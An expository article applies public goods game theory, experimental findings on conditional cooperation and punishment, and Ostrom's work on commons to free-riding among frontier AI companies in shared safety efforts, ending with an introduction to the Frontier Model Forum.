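# Free-riding and unequal contribution in shared AI safety efforts

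## Shared safety work and the free-rider problem

Free-riding on AI safety means benefiting from a shared safety effort while contributing less than one's agreed or expected share. Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models among the most capable of their time, compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also do some safety work together. They fund joint bodies, warn each other of threats, test each other's models and promise to hold back under certain conditions. A standing arrangement of this kind among separate organisations, often rivals, is called a consortium. Its members contribute different amounts, and many can use what the others produce even if they did not help produce it.

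Economists have long studied this situation as the public goods problem, and writers on AI have borrowed their tools. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, described careful AI development as a collective action problem. All companies would be better off if they all took care, but each expects to gain by taking less care and moving faster. They added that nobody knew whether such a problem would arise or how bad it would be.

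### What AI companies pool

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead, lists ways AI companies can cooperate. These include joint testing, reports of incidents and near-misses, exchange of safety methods, shared computing power, common standards, and agreements to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. Money mostly moves through intermediaries such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit with a fund for outside safety research.

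These contributions differ in who can benefit from them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as one that is available to all and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A club good is a shared benefit that members can withhold from outsiders.

| What members put in | What comes of it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
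| Fees and grants for research | Published findings and tools | Everyone (public good) |
| Warnings about threats and incidents | Earlier defence against the same attack | Those on the distribution list (club good) |
| Tests of each other's models | Knowledge of particular flaws, better test methods | The two companies, until they publish |
| Work on standards | A common way to test and report | Everyone (public good) |
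| Restraint, such as a delayed release | Lower risk of a disaster | Everyone, including companies that did not hold back (public good) |
| Computing power | Capacity for safety experiments | One user at a time, so neither kind |

The members of a consortium can limit some benefits to those who contribute. If they share threat warnings only among themselves, they can cut off a member that never sends any, though outsiders then lose the protection too. They cannot exclude anyone from the benefits of restraint. The philosopher Tim Juvshik made this point in 2023 about an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. A company that ignored the letter would have got ahead commercially while sharing in whatever safety the others' pause produced.

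*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) gives two reasons why safety research tends to be undersupplied. The findings spill over to competitors, and the costs fall at the start, before anyone knows whether the work will succeed. One remedy in the paper is to require AI companies to join a mutual insurer, which would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

### A consortium of four

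A simple game shows the size of the temptation. Each member *i* starts a round with an endowment *e* and contributes some amount *c*ᵢ to a common pot. It ends the round with

*e* − *c*ᵢ + *a* × (sum of all contributions).

The number *a* is the return that every member gets from each unit in the pot, whether or not that member contributed. The free-rider problem arises when *a* is below 1 and *n* × *a* is above 1, where *n* is the number of members. Each unit contributed then returns less than one unit to the member that contributed it but more than one unit to the group as a whole.

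Take four members with *e* = 20 and *a* = 0.4. A unit in the pot costs its giver 1 and returns 0.4 to each of the four, or 1.6 in total. If every member contributes either everything or nothing, the payoffs are these:

| Members contributing | Each contributor gets | Each free rider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A member gains 12 by keeping its 20 units, whatever the others do. If all four keep their units, each ends with 20 instead of the 32 it would have had if all had contributed. The table also gives some idea of when free-riding would make the consortium collapse rather than just cause resentment. With one free rider, the three contributors earn 24 each, which is galling when the free rider earns 44 but still better than the 20 they would have if everyone stopped contributing. With two free riders, the remaining contributors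 earn only 16 each, so they would be better off with no consortium at all.

In laboratory versions of this game, people initially give more than the calculation predicts. The calculation is still the usual baseline for companies, whose managers answer to investors.

### Repetition and the speed of detection

Consortium members interact repeatedly, which changes the incentive to free-ride. Suppose that the four play round after round and that all contributions end for good once the members detect a free rider, a rule game theorists call a grim trigger. Let *d* be the discount factor, the weight a member puts on next round's payoff relative to this round's. A member that keeps contributing gets 32 every round, for a discounted total of 32/(1 − *d*). A member that stops gets 44 once and 20 in every later round, for a total of 44 + 20*d*/(1 − *d*). Continuing to contribute yields at least as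 much as stopping when *d* is 0.5 or more.

That result assumes detection after a single round. If detection takes *k* rounds, the free rider collects 44 in each of them before its income drops to 20, and the condition becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5.

| Rounds until detection | Lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The members have to catch a free rider within the time it takes for the value it places on future payoffs to fall by half, so they must catch a less patient company sooner. A company may be impatient because it wants quick profit, or because it expects the race to be decided soon and so has little reason to care about later rounds. Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a game that companies play only once, with weaker reasons to cooperate.

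In the game, players can detect free-riding without an inspector. A contributor that receives 24 units instead of the expected 32 knows that someone has kept back 20. But safety work mainly prevents accidents, and a company cannot tell from a year without accidents whether its rivals did their share. Shared safety efforts therefore need verification, in which someone other than the member checks that it did what it promised.

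A grim trigger may not deter a member that expects to be forgiven. After one member defects, the other three would earn 24 each by continuing to cooperate without it but only 20 each by carrying out their threat, so they have a reason to forgive. With a club good, they can instead exclude the defector, which leaves it with 20, and keep their own 24. They can't do this with restraint, because nobody can exclude a company from a safer world.

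*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes the effect of delay in a setting closer to the AI race. It models two firms that each choose a development speed of up to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes what safety knowledge can handle, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. They can race, or they can keep capability level with safety knowledge. Each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag *L*, when the rival deploys a model it had kept internal.

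A firm that breaks the pace in secret builds a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before its rival can react. If the lag *L* is six months and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), the lead equals three months of full-speed development, and the firm keeps it even if the rival then starts to race. Whether the lag matters depends on how dangerous racing is. When the hazard is low, no equilibrium keeps both firms to the pace, however short the lag. When the hazard is high enough, pacing can hold at any lag, since neither firm wants to run ahead of safety. In between, pacing holds only if the lag stays below a critical length. Outside evaluators who can see internal models would do the most good in this middle range, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, as an example.

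Faster detection does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents an earlier model in which a firm that stops developing cannot start again. In that model, slow detection can make endless racing self-enforcing, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to notice and stop in time. Faster detection removes that outcome but tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. If each firm also suspects that the other might be the kind that never stops, a moderate improvement in monitoring can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and only a larger improvement restores it. Both papers are theoretical, assume two firms and convenient functional forms, and do not estimate how short a detection lag real companies would need.

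What the inspector measures also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) simulates a race in which every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its resources to safety. Risk falls, but racing laboratories raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most the model allows. When each unit of safety work is made more effective in the same model, the race speeds up and offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. An auditor who checked only the safety budget would report full compliance in both cases.

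### Large members and small ones

The example so far has assumed four identical members, but the members of real consortia differ. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member whose own return from a shared good exceeds its cost will provide the good alone, and that the smaller members will let it. Suppose one of the four has a return of 1.2 on each unit in the pot, perhaps because it has the most business to lose after an accident, while the others stay at 0.4. The large member contributes all 20 of its units unprompted, since doing so leaves it with 24 instead of 20. Each small member contributes nothing and ends up with 28. Olson described such outcomes as the small exploiting the great.

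Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when reliability depends on everyone's total effort, the member with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. That member provides too little reliability, because it stops when its own benefit no longer covers the cost of more effort and ignores the benefit to the others. The work may also cost more than necessary, because the member that cares most is not always the one that can do it at the lowest cost.

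*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a related pattern in the AI supply chain. One company provides a language model, and several firms build products on it, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. The provider's safety training helps every product, and the firms respond by cutting their own safety spending, in some cases to nothing, although the total never falls as a result. The provider may still spend less than would be best for the industry as a whole, because its fees recover only part of the benefit it creates. The firms pay for access, so they are not fully free-riding. Tsoy's model covers everyday faults such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

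Showing that a company is free-riding takes more evidence than showing that it contributes less than others. If a consortium sets fees in proportion to revenue, a company with a tenth of another's revenue pays a tenth as much and owes nothing more. If the fee is flat, everyone pays the same, and the small company may have more reason to complain. Shares can reasonably depend on ability to pay, expected benefit, the cost of doing the work, or the amount of risk each member creates, and these criteria lead to different shares. Blomquist and colleagues lean towards the last when they warn that talk of shared responsibility must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power to make development safe. Contributions in kind are also hard to compare. One company may lend researchers, another may open its model to testers and a third may delay a product, and no market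 price converts one into another. A consortium therefore cannot verify a charge of free-riding unless there is an agreed, or at least expected, share to measure contributions against.

### Three ways contributions combine

The pot in the four-member game is the sum of all contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods work differently. Sometimes the group gets only the smallest amount that any member provides (the weakest link), and sometimes only the largest (the best shot). Varian illustrates the difference with a city's defences, which may depend on the combined work of all the builders, on the lowest point of a single wall, or on the tallest of several walls.

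Shared AI safety work includes examples of each. Grants for outside research roughly add up, since each further grant pays for another project. A reliable test for a dangerous ability is closer to a best shot, because once one company has built and published a good one, the second-best test adds little. Safeguards against misuse follow the weakest link when several companies' models could give similar help to, say, someone planning a cyberattack, because the attacker needs only the model with the poorest safeguards. Restraint also follows the weakest link in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where the danger depends on whichever firm is further ahead.

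Suppose four companies each put in 10 units of effort and one drops to 2. A good that depends on total effort falls from 40 to 32. A best-shot good, which depends on the largest contribution, stays at 10. A weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest, falls from 10 to 2, and the other three companies' effort above 2 units adds nothing.

A company has little temptation to free-ride under the weakest-link rule, because cutting its effort immediately lowers its own protection. Under the best-shot rule, it can stop altogether and lose nothing, as long as someone else carries on. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions. The results strongly confirmed the expectation that people would free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule.

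In a consortium, the most common kind of free-riding may therefore do the least harm to the result. If one company builds the dangerous-ability test and five use it, the test is as good as it would have been with six builders. The harm comes when all six wait for another to start, or when the one builder tires of the arrangement. Varian shows that the weakest-link case has a range of stable outcomes, down to no effort at all, because no member gains by exceeding the lowest effort it expects from the others. The best attainable level depends on the member with the least to gain relative to its costs, and when costs differ, each new member adds to the chance of including a weak one. He finds that making each member liable for any failure does not in general produce the right level of effort. A standard of due care does, if only members that fall below it pay damages, and it also lets members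 know what level to expect from each other. For misuse safeguards, this supports a common minimum that outsiders check at every company, with most attention to the company that seems least interested.

### Five factors for cooperation, and what verification changes

Askell and colleagues start from a game between two companies that can each cooperate, by keeping up an acceptable investment in responsible development, or defect. Company 1 believes with probability *p* that company 2 will cooperate. Write *A* for its payoff when both cooperate, *B* when it cooperates alone, *C* when it defects against a cooperator and *D* when both defect. Cooperation is then rational for it if

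*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* > *pC* + (1 − *p*)*D*.

Each term can move, and this gives the five factors.

| Factor | Meaning | Does verification change it? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | *p* is high | Yes, by supplying evidence of what others do |
| Shared upside | *A* is high | No |
| Low exposure | *B* is not much of a loss | Yes, a lone cooperator finds out sooner and can stop |
| Low advantage | *C* is not much of a gain | Yes, the defector has less time before others respond |
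| Shared downside | *D* is bad for everyone | No |

The paper's discussion of openness points to the same three factors: trust, exposure and advantage. Inspections don't change the upside or downside, which depend on what safe AI is worth and how bad an accident would be. Other measures can also change exposure and advantage. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for general readers, gives the example of EU rules that required lead-free solder in electronics. A manufacturer that complied had little to fear from a competitor that didn't, because the competitor could not sell in the EU.

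Applying this inequality to the four-member game shows how far trust and verification depend on each other. Trust makes no difference in a single round, because free-riding yields 12 more whatever the others do, but it matters when the game is repeated. Suppose a member with a discount factor *d* of 0.8 thinks that the other three will either contribute until they detect a free rider or never contribute at all, and that it takes *k* rounds to find out which. Contributing is better only if *p*, the member's confidence in the first possibility, exceeds (1 − *d*ᵏ)/*d*ᵏ. This threshold is 25 percent if detection takes one round, 56 percent if it takes two, and 95 percent if it takes three. If it takes four, even a member certain that the others will contribute until they detect a free rider does better by free-riding.

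LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulated 100 AI researchers in groups of up to 20, where an ethical norm succeeds only if enough members of a group follow it. Cooperation was most successful in small groups, when complying required little sacrifice and members saw a high risk of failure. However, LaCroix and Mohseni assumed that everyone who claims to comply does so, which a consortium of rivals cannot take for granted.

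These models leave out some difficulties of verification. Askell and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to keep some things closed, including private data, code tied to proprietary systems, and easily misused models. They also concede that cooperation in practice comes in degrees, and that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement. Even a fast and honest inspector may be unable to check a promise to "invest adequately in safety", because no observation would count as a breach of it.

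## How people respond to free riders in experiments and village commons

People who play the four-member game in a laboratory at first contribute more than a purely self-interested player would. They then adjust their contributions to what the others do, and some will give up part of their own earnings to reduce a free rider's.

### Conditional cooperators

*Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) measured how much people give when they know what others have given. The payoffs match the four-member example, but in tokens. The 44 participants were students at the University of Zurich, none of them in economics.

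Each student chose an ordinary contribution and also filled in a table of 21 rows, stating how much he or she would give if the other three gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, 2 tokens and so on up to 20. A die then selected one member of each group. That member gave the amount in the table row that matched the others' average, and the other three gave their ordinary contributions. Any row could therefore cost the student real money. The group played only once, so nobody could gain by encouraging the others to give more later.

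A student who cared only about money would have written 21 zeros, and 13 of the 44 did. Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these types.

Most conditional cooperators contributed somewhat less than the others' average, which Fischbacher and colleagues call a self-serving bias. Only four of the 22 matched the average exactly in every row of their tables, and 11.9 percent of the entries across all 22 tables were above it.

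The result also counts against two simple explanations of why people give, altruism and the pleasure of giving. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* points out that people driven by either motive would give the same amount in this game whatever the others did.

### Why contributions run down

When the game is repeated, contributions nearly always fall. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) found that the main cause was people giving slightly less than they expected others to give, rather than the selfish minority or growing pessimism about others.

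Their 140 students filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds, in new random groups each time. In every round they guessed what the other three would give, and earned a little extra for a good guess. The tables showed that 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent were free riders. Average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the ten rounds under different assumptions. They had estimated that people form each new expectation as a weighted average of their last expectation (weight 0.57) and what the others had just given (weight 0.42). When the simulated players used this rule and matched their expectations in full, contributions stayed roughly level, which rules out pessimism as the driving force. When the players followed the tables that the students had filled in, contributions fell much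 as they had in the laboratory. They also fell in a version without any free riders, in which every player was the same average person and gave

0.956 + 0.425 × (the others' average contribution).

If such people expect the others to repeat their last contribution, an average contribution of 8 tokens drops to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1. The actual decline was slower because the students only partly revised their expectations each round. Contributions decline even without free riders, though free riders speed up the decline.

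Contributions to a consortium could decline in the same way if every company means to do its part, but a little less than the rest, and no single company would be to blame. Verification alone wouldn't stop the decline, because a company that learns for certain that its rivals gave 8 may still give only 4 or 5. The consortium would also need something that keeps members from undershooting, such as an agreed minimum or a sanction.

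### The price of resentment

A free rider does more than lower the total. The contributors also see someone else profit from their effort, and many people will give up money to avoid that. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a way to put a number on this feeling in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). In their model, a person's satisfaction is

*U* = own earnings − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which others are behind).

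Both averages include all the other members, and a member who is not ahead (or not behind) counts as zero. The envy weight *α* measures how much a person dislikes earning less than others, and the guilt weight *β* measures how much they dislike earning more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *β* is below 1 and that it is no larger than *α*, which means a person dislikes being behind at least as much as being ahead.

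In the four-member game with one free rider, each contributor earns 24 and the free rider earns 44. A contributor earns 20 less than the free rider and the same as the other two contributors, so the average shortfall is 20/3, or about 6.7. With an envy weight of 1, the contributor's satisfaction is 24 − 6.7, or about 17.3. If nobody contributed, all four would earn 20 with no envy, so by this measure the contributors would rather see the consortium end. This is true for any envy weight above 0.6, since at 0.6 a contributor's satisfaction is 24 − 0.6 × 20/3, or 20.

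The model also shows how hard it is to sustain contributions by goodwill alone. Suppose all four members contribute and earn 32 each. A member who stops contributing earns 44 but ends up 20 ahead of each of the others, which lowers that member's satisfaction to 44 − 20*β*. The member will therefore keep contributing only if *β* is at least 0.6.

Now suppose one member is a known free rider who feels no guilt. If another member also stops contributing, its earnings rise from 24 to 36, which matches the free rider and puts it 20 ahead of the two remaining contributors. Its satisfaction changes from 24 − 6.7*α* to 36 − 13.3*β*. Because *β* cannot exceed *α*, the member would keep contributing only if its guilt weight *β* were at least 1.8, and the model does not allow a weight above 1. The next member has even more reason to stop. With these payoffs, one member whom the others know to be purely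 selfish is enough to bring all contributions to zero.

### Envy, reciprocity and self-protection

People may have reasons other than envy for contributing less when someone else free-rides. They may be acting from reciprocity, treating others as kindly or unkindly as others treat them, or they may be protecting themselves from having to cover everyone else's share.

Kerr (1983), in *Motivation losses in task-performing groups*, tested what he named the sucker effect, in which people reduce their effort when a capable partner lets them do the work. The experiment confirmed the effect, which was particularly strong in men. Kurzban et al. (2001) describe a similar fear of being exploited in public goods games. On their account, players want the group to do well but won't risk giving much more than the others. They begin with a moderate amount, accepting a small risk of unfairness in the hope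 that others will do the same.

These motives are easier to tell apart when people give more than when they cut back, since all of them can lead people to cut back. In the table experiment, the member whose table counted was in effect moving last, with the others' contributions already fixed. If the others have given 20 each, a last mover who gives nothing is 20 ahead of them and has nobody to envy. The others also can't exploit someone who moves last. Envy and self-protection therefore don't explain why so many people give more in that position, but reciprocity does, and so does the guilt term in Fehr and Schmidt's model.

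In a consortium, members' motive for reacting to a shortfall affects which remedy will work. Suppose a small AI company joins a programme of mutual model testing but has no staff to spare for it. Its partners will hardly envy it if it earns less than they do. A partner moved by reciprocity may also excuse it, once it is clear that the company could not have done more. A partner trying to protect itself will still hold back, because the others must do the extra work whatever the reason for the shortfall. That partner might be persuaded to take part if everyone contributed in small instalments, or if no pledge were binding until the others had contributed.

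When partners envy a rich company that skips the work and spends the savings on its own products, an explanation won't help much. The partners are likely to want the gap in earnings closed.

### Letting members punish each other

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave players a way to close that gap by punishing each other. The payoffs were again those of the four-member game, and 112 students in Zurich played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the punishment rounds, players saw what each member had given and could assign each of the others up to ten points. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's earnings from that round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 2 for two, 4 for three, and so on up to 30 for ten. Nobody received the money the target lost.

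Some students stayed with the same three partners throughout, while others met a new random group each round. Their average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

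Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible and dropped as soon as it ended, which suggests that much of the increase came from the threat of punishment. In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of the students gave all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. In the last round without it, 53 percent of the same students gave nothing.

The players assigned most of their punishment points to people who gave less than the others, and assigned more points the larger the shortfall. In the fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 points. In 89 percent of the 125 cases in which players in fixed groups punished someone who had held tokens back, that person gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

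Three penalty points make free-riding less profitable than contributing, which should deter even someone who cares only about money. A free rider who earns 44 tokens keeps 39.6 after one point, 35.2 after two and 30.8 after three, while a member who contributes along with everyone else earns 32. If each of the three contributors assigns one point, the penalty costs them 1 token apiece and the free rider 13.2.

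The same calculations show why contributors may fail to punish: punishing is itself a contribution to a public good, and members can free-ride on it. If a contributor with an envy weight of 1 and no sense of guilt punishes alone, with one point, that person's satisfaction falls from 17.3 to 16.8, because the other two contributors enjoy the cut in the free rider's earnings without paying for it. If all three assign a point, satisfaction rises to 20.4, slightly more than any one of them would get by leaving the punishing to the other two. The threat therefore depends on each contributor believing that the others will join in.

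Punishment also reduces the whole group's earnings. In the early rounds, groups with punishment earned less than groups without it. The fixed groups with punishment earned more from the fourth round on, and roughly 20 percent more by the last round. The changing groups with punishment earned more only in the last two rounds. A short-lived consortium might end before it makes up the early losses.

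### Anger as a motive

Self-interest can't easily explain why anybody paid to punish. Elster (2005) notes that in one set of these experiments no participant met another more than once, so a punisher could not build a reputation for toughness. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in the longer draft of *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, report that free-riding caused strong negative emotions among cooperators, which were stronger the further the free rider fell below the group's standard. They add that people angry enough to punish at a loss make a believable threat, which a calculating person could not. Fehr and Gaechter (2003), in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, also name negative emotions as the immediate cause of punishment that brings the punisher no material gain.

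It is less clear that people will punish free riders on behalf of others. *Do humans really punish altruistically?* describes an experiment designed to remove possible flaws in earlier ones. The victims of unfair treatment punished the offender, but people who only witnessed it did not. The witnesses felt more envy of the offender's gains than moral anger. The paper also suggests that some of the earlier evidence arose because people predict their own feelings badly. A consortium that relies on members to punish offences against others may therefore find that nobody does, so it would be safer to assign someone that job.

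### How punishment goes wrong

Even in the Zurich experiment, some players punished people who had given more than average. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants said that some punishers had made mistakes, some wanted to earn more than the others, and some very generous players thought even an above-average contribution was too low. Participants also said that free riders punished cooperators in revenge for punishment points they had received or expected.

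Such attacks were rare in Zurich but are common in some other places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players punished high contributors about as readily as low ones, and punishment increased cooperation little or not at all. Punishing high contributors was more common where people were more tolerant of cheating on taxes or benefits and had less confidence in the rule of law.

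In most of these experiments, people who were punished could not retaliate against a particular punisher. Engelmann and Nikiforakis let people punish almost anyone at any time, including in retaliation. When retaliation was impossible, groups earned more with punishment than without it, as in earlier studies. When it was possible, the researchers found no evidence that earnings rose over time relative to groups without punishment.

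The benefit of punishment also depends on who is playing. *Norms of Punishment* (Bortolotti, Casari and Pancotto, 2015) compared students with members of the general population from the same area and culture. Without punishment, the students cooperated less. The chance to punish raised cooperation among the students but not in the general population, so the students ended up cooperating more.

Punishment can leave groups worse off when records of who contributed are faulty. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Attila Ambrus and Ben Greiner (2012) had groups of three play 50 rounds in which each member either contributed or didn't. In one version, the players saw a true record. In the other, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of being recorded as a failure to contribute. With true records, harsher punishment meant higher earnings. With faulty records, ordinary punishment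 left groups worse off than no punishment, even in the long run. Severe punishment raised cooperation, but the gain only about covered the cost of punishing.

With an error rate of 10 percent, false accusations add up quickly. If all four members of a consortium contribute, the chance that at least one of them looks like a free rider in a given round is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. Over ten rounds it is above 98 percent. Under the grim trigger, a false alarm would end cooperation among honest members after about three rounds on average. When an inspector reports that a company appears to have skipped its share, the company should be able to appeal, and the penalty for a single unfavorable report should be small.

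### Fair shares among unequal members

Unequal members can look at the same figures and disagree about who is free-riding. Suppose one of the four companies starts with 40 units and the other three with 20 each. They want a pot of 50, which returns 20 to every member. Three rules for sharing the cost all sound fair:

| Rule | Large company gives | Each small company gives | Large company ends with | Each small company ends with |
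|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts | 12.5 | 12.5 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Equal proportions | 20 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Equal final earnings | 27.5 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |

If the large company gives 20, it gives exactly its share under equal proportions, more than its share under equal amounts, and 7.5 less than its share under equal earnings. A small company that believes in equal earnings will resent the large company, even if the large company believes it has behaved well.

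Members may also benefit unequally from the shared good. Suppose all four again start with 20 units, but one gets a return of 0.8 per unit in the pot instead of 0.4. If everyone contributes everything, that member ends with 64 and the others with 32 each. The group could insist on equal earnings, but since the favoured member has only 20 units to give, the others would have to cut their contributions to about 5.5. All four would then end with about 29, which is less than any of them gets under full contribution. A group that dislikes unequal earnings enough may still choose this.

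Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) cite a series of experiments in which groups reached the efficient outcome less often when their members valued the shared good differently. Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, asked people with no stake in the game what members ought to give, and got clear but conflicting answers, based on efficiency, equality or equity. In the games themselves, every type of group slid towards free-riding when members could not punish each other. When they could, groups settled on stable standards and enforced them despite these conflicting views, and the standard differed with the kind of inequality in the group.

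In *Social Dilemmas among Unequals* (2019), Oliver Hauser, Christian Hilbe and colleagues studied groups whose members differed in how much they started with and in how much good each unit they contributed did. Groups did best when the more productive members also started with more, and cooperation quickly broke down when the less productive members did. Extreme inequality prevented cooperation in their mathematical model, but some inequality in resources could help when members differed in productivity. By analogy, it may matter less that one AI company has far more computing power than its partners if that company can also do the most useful safety work with it.

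### Watching the water and the forest

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter shows players each other's contributions on a screen. Farmers who share a canal or a forest have to find out for themselves what others contribute, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how they do it. *Governing the Commons* (1990) covers many cases, including the irrigation communities of eastern Spain, some of which have run their own canals for centuries.

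In dry months, a farmer who takes extra water leaves less for everyone downstream. Where farmers take water in turn, much of the monitoring takes no extra effort. The farmer whose turn is about to end would like to run over, and the next one, waiting nearby, would like to start early. Each prevents the other from cheating by being there. Both have a strong reason to be present and notice cheating at once, so there is almost none of the detection delay that made cooperation so much harder to sustain in the repeated game.

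The farmers also jointly pay guards to patrol the canals, and they choose the officials who supervise the guards. A guard who takes bribes or ignores violations is therefore accountable to the people who lose water. In Valencia, the elected heads of the canals form a court that hears complaints in public every week outside the cathedral.

Ostrom found that long-lived commons tend to have graduated sanctions, which depend on how serious the offence is and whether the person has offended before. She was surprised by how small the first fines were. Her explanation is that almost anyone may be tempted to break a rule in a bad year. A small fine shows the offender that others are watching, and shows everyone else that cheats get caught, which makes them more willing to follow the rules. A heavy fine on someone in unusual difficulty could cause resentment and make that person less willing to cooperate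 afterwards.

Ostrom derived her principles from systems that had lasted a long time, and those cases alone can't show which features made them last. She also compared them with systems that had failed or were fragile, which lacked many of the same features. This comparison strengthens the case for her principles, though the communities differed in other ways too.

In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) combined an experiment with field data on 49 groups in Ethiopia that manage forests as common property. Members played a public goods game for money, which showed how many in each group were conditional cooperators. The researchers also asked how much time people spent patrolling the forest, and used its stock of young trees to assess its condition.

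The share of conditional cooperators varied widely between groups, and groups with more of them had forests in better condition. Members of these groups also spent more time patrolling. People who contribute only if others do have good reason to monitor them. Group membership was not random, so something else about a village might have produced both cooperative people and healthy forests. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that the types of contributor found in laboratory games matter outside the laboratory.

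### From individuals to companies

Companies make decisions differently from a student with 20 tokens. Managers decide with other people's money, directors can overrule them, and shareholders may object to spending that benefits a rival. Another reason for caution in applying the experiments to companies is that a result about punishment did not hold for both students and the general population in the same area.

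Contributions from companies would probably also decline over time, as they do in the experiments. The decline requires only that each member gives somewhat less than it expects from the others, and a finance department has more reason to aim for that than a student does. Companies may also have no wish to match what others give, unlike conditional cooperators, in which case contributions would start lower.

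The finding about resentment seems the least likely to apply to companies, which have no feelings, although their founders and researchers do. Governments have complained for decades about unequal defence spending in NATO. But competition can have the same effect as envy even if nobody feels resentful. Suppose the free rider in the four-member game uses the 20 units it kept to win customers from the other three, costing them 20 units in total. Each contributor's earnings then fall from 24 to about 17.3, the same figure as for a person with an envy weight of 1, but here the loss is in money. A board that cares only about profit would then prefer no consortium to one with a free rider. This reason applies only if the members compete for the same customers.

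Anger leads people to punish free riders even when they lose money by doing so. A company's board would want a better reason, and it may have one if the companies keep working together, because punishment can then be profitable. In the Zurich experiment, assigning three punishment points to a free rider would cost one company 4 units. If the free rider then contributes fully, the company's earnings per round rise from 24 to 32 units, so it recovers the 4 units within one round. But the free rider will keep contributing only if it expects to be punished again for stopping. Each company would also prefer to leave the punishing to another, and the target may retaliate, for instance by withholding its own threat warnings. Competition law could also limit punishment, because a joint refusal to deal with a rival may count as an illegal boycott.

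Companies can track their partners' conduct more easily than the students could. Fehr and Gächter hid the players' identities and shuffled the order of contributions on the screen, so nobody could follow one member's record from round to round. AI companies know who their partners are and can remember a broken promise for years. Elster observes that, depending on the rules of the game, selfish players may imitate altruistic ones or the other way round. A company with no concern for fairness may therefore behave like a conditional cooperator if its record is visible and its partners respond to it.

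Monitoring is harder to transfer to AI companies. A farmer can see whether the gate is open, but a company can't see how carefully a rival tested a model before release. Mutual testing comes closest to the watch kept by a farmer waiting for his turn, because a company examining a competitor's model has its own reasons to look hard and learns something about the competitor's safety work. It would learn little about research budgets or about models the competitor keeps internal. For those, a consortium would need the equivalent of the canal guard, someone all the members pay and no single member can dismiss. It would also need a penalty as mild as a first fine, because if expulsion is the only sanction, members will hesitate to use it for a first or doubtful offence.

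## Fees, grants and shared information in the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum works out best practices, supports safety research, and helps companies, governments and researchers exchange information. It concentrates on severe dangers, such as AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Its members contribute money, staff time and warnings about threats. The Forum publishes totals for the money but very little about what each company gives.

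### Members and entry criteria

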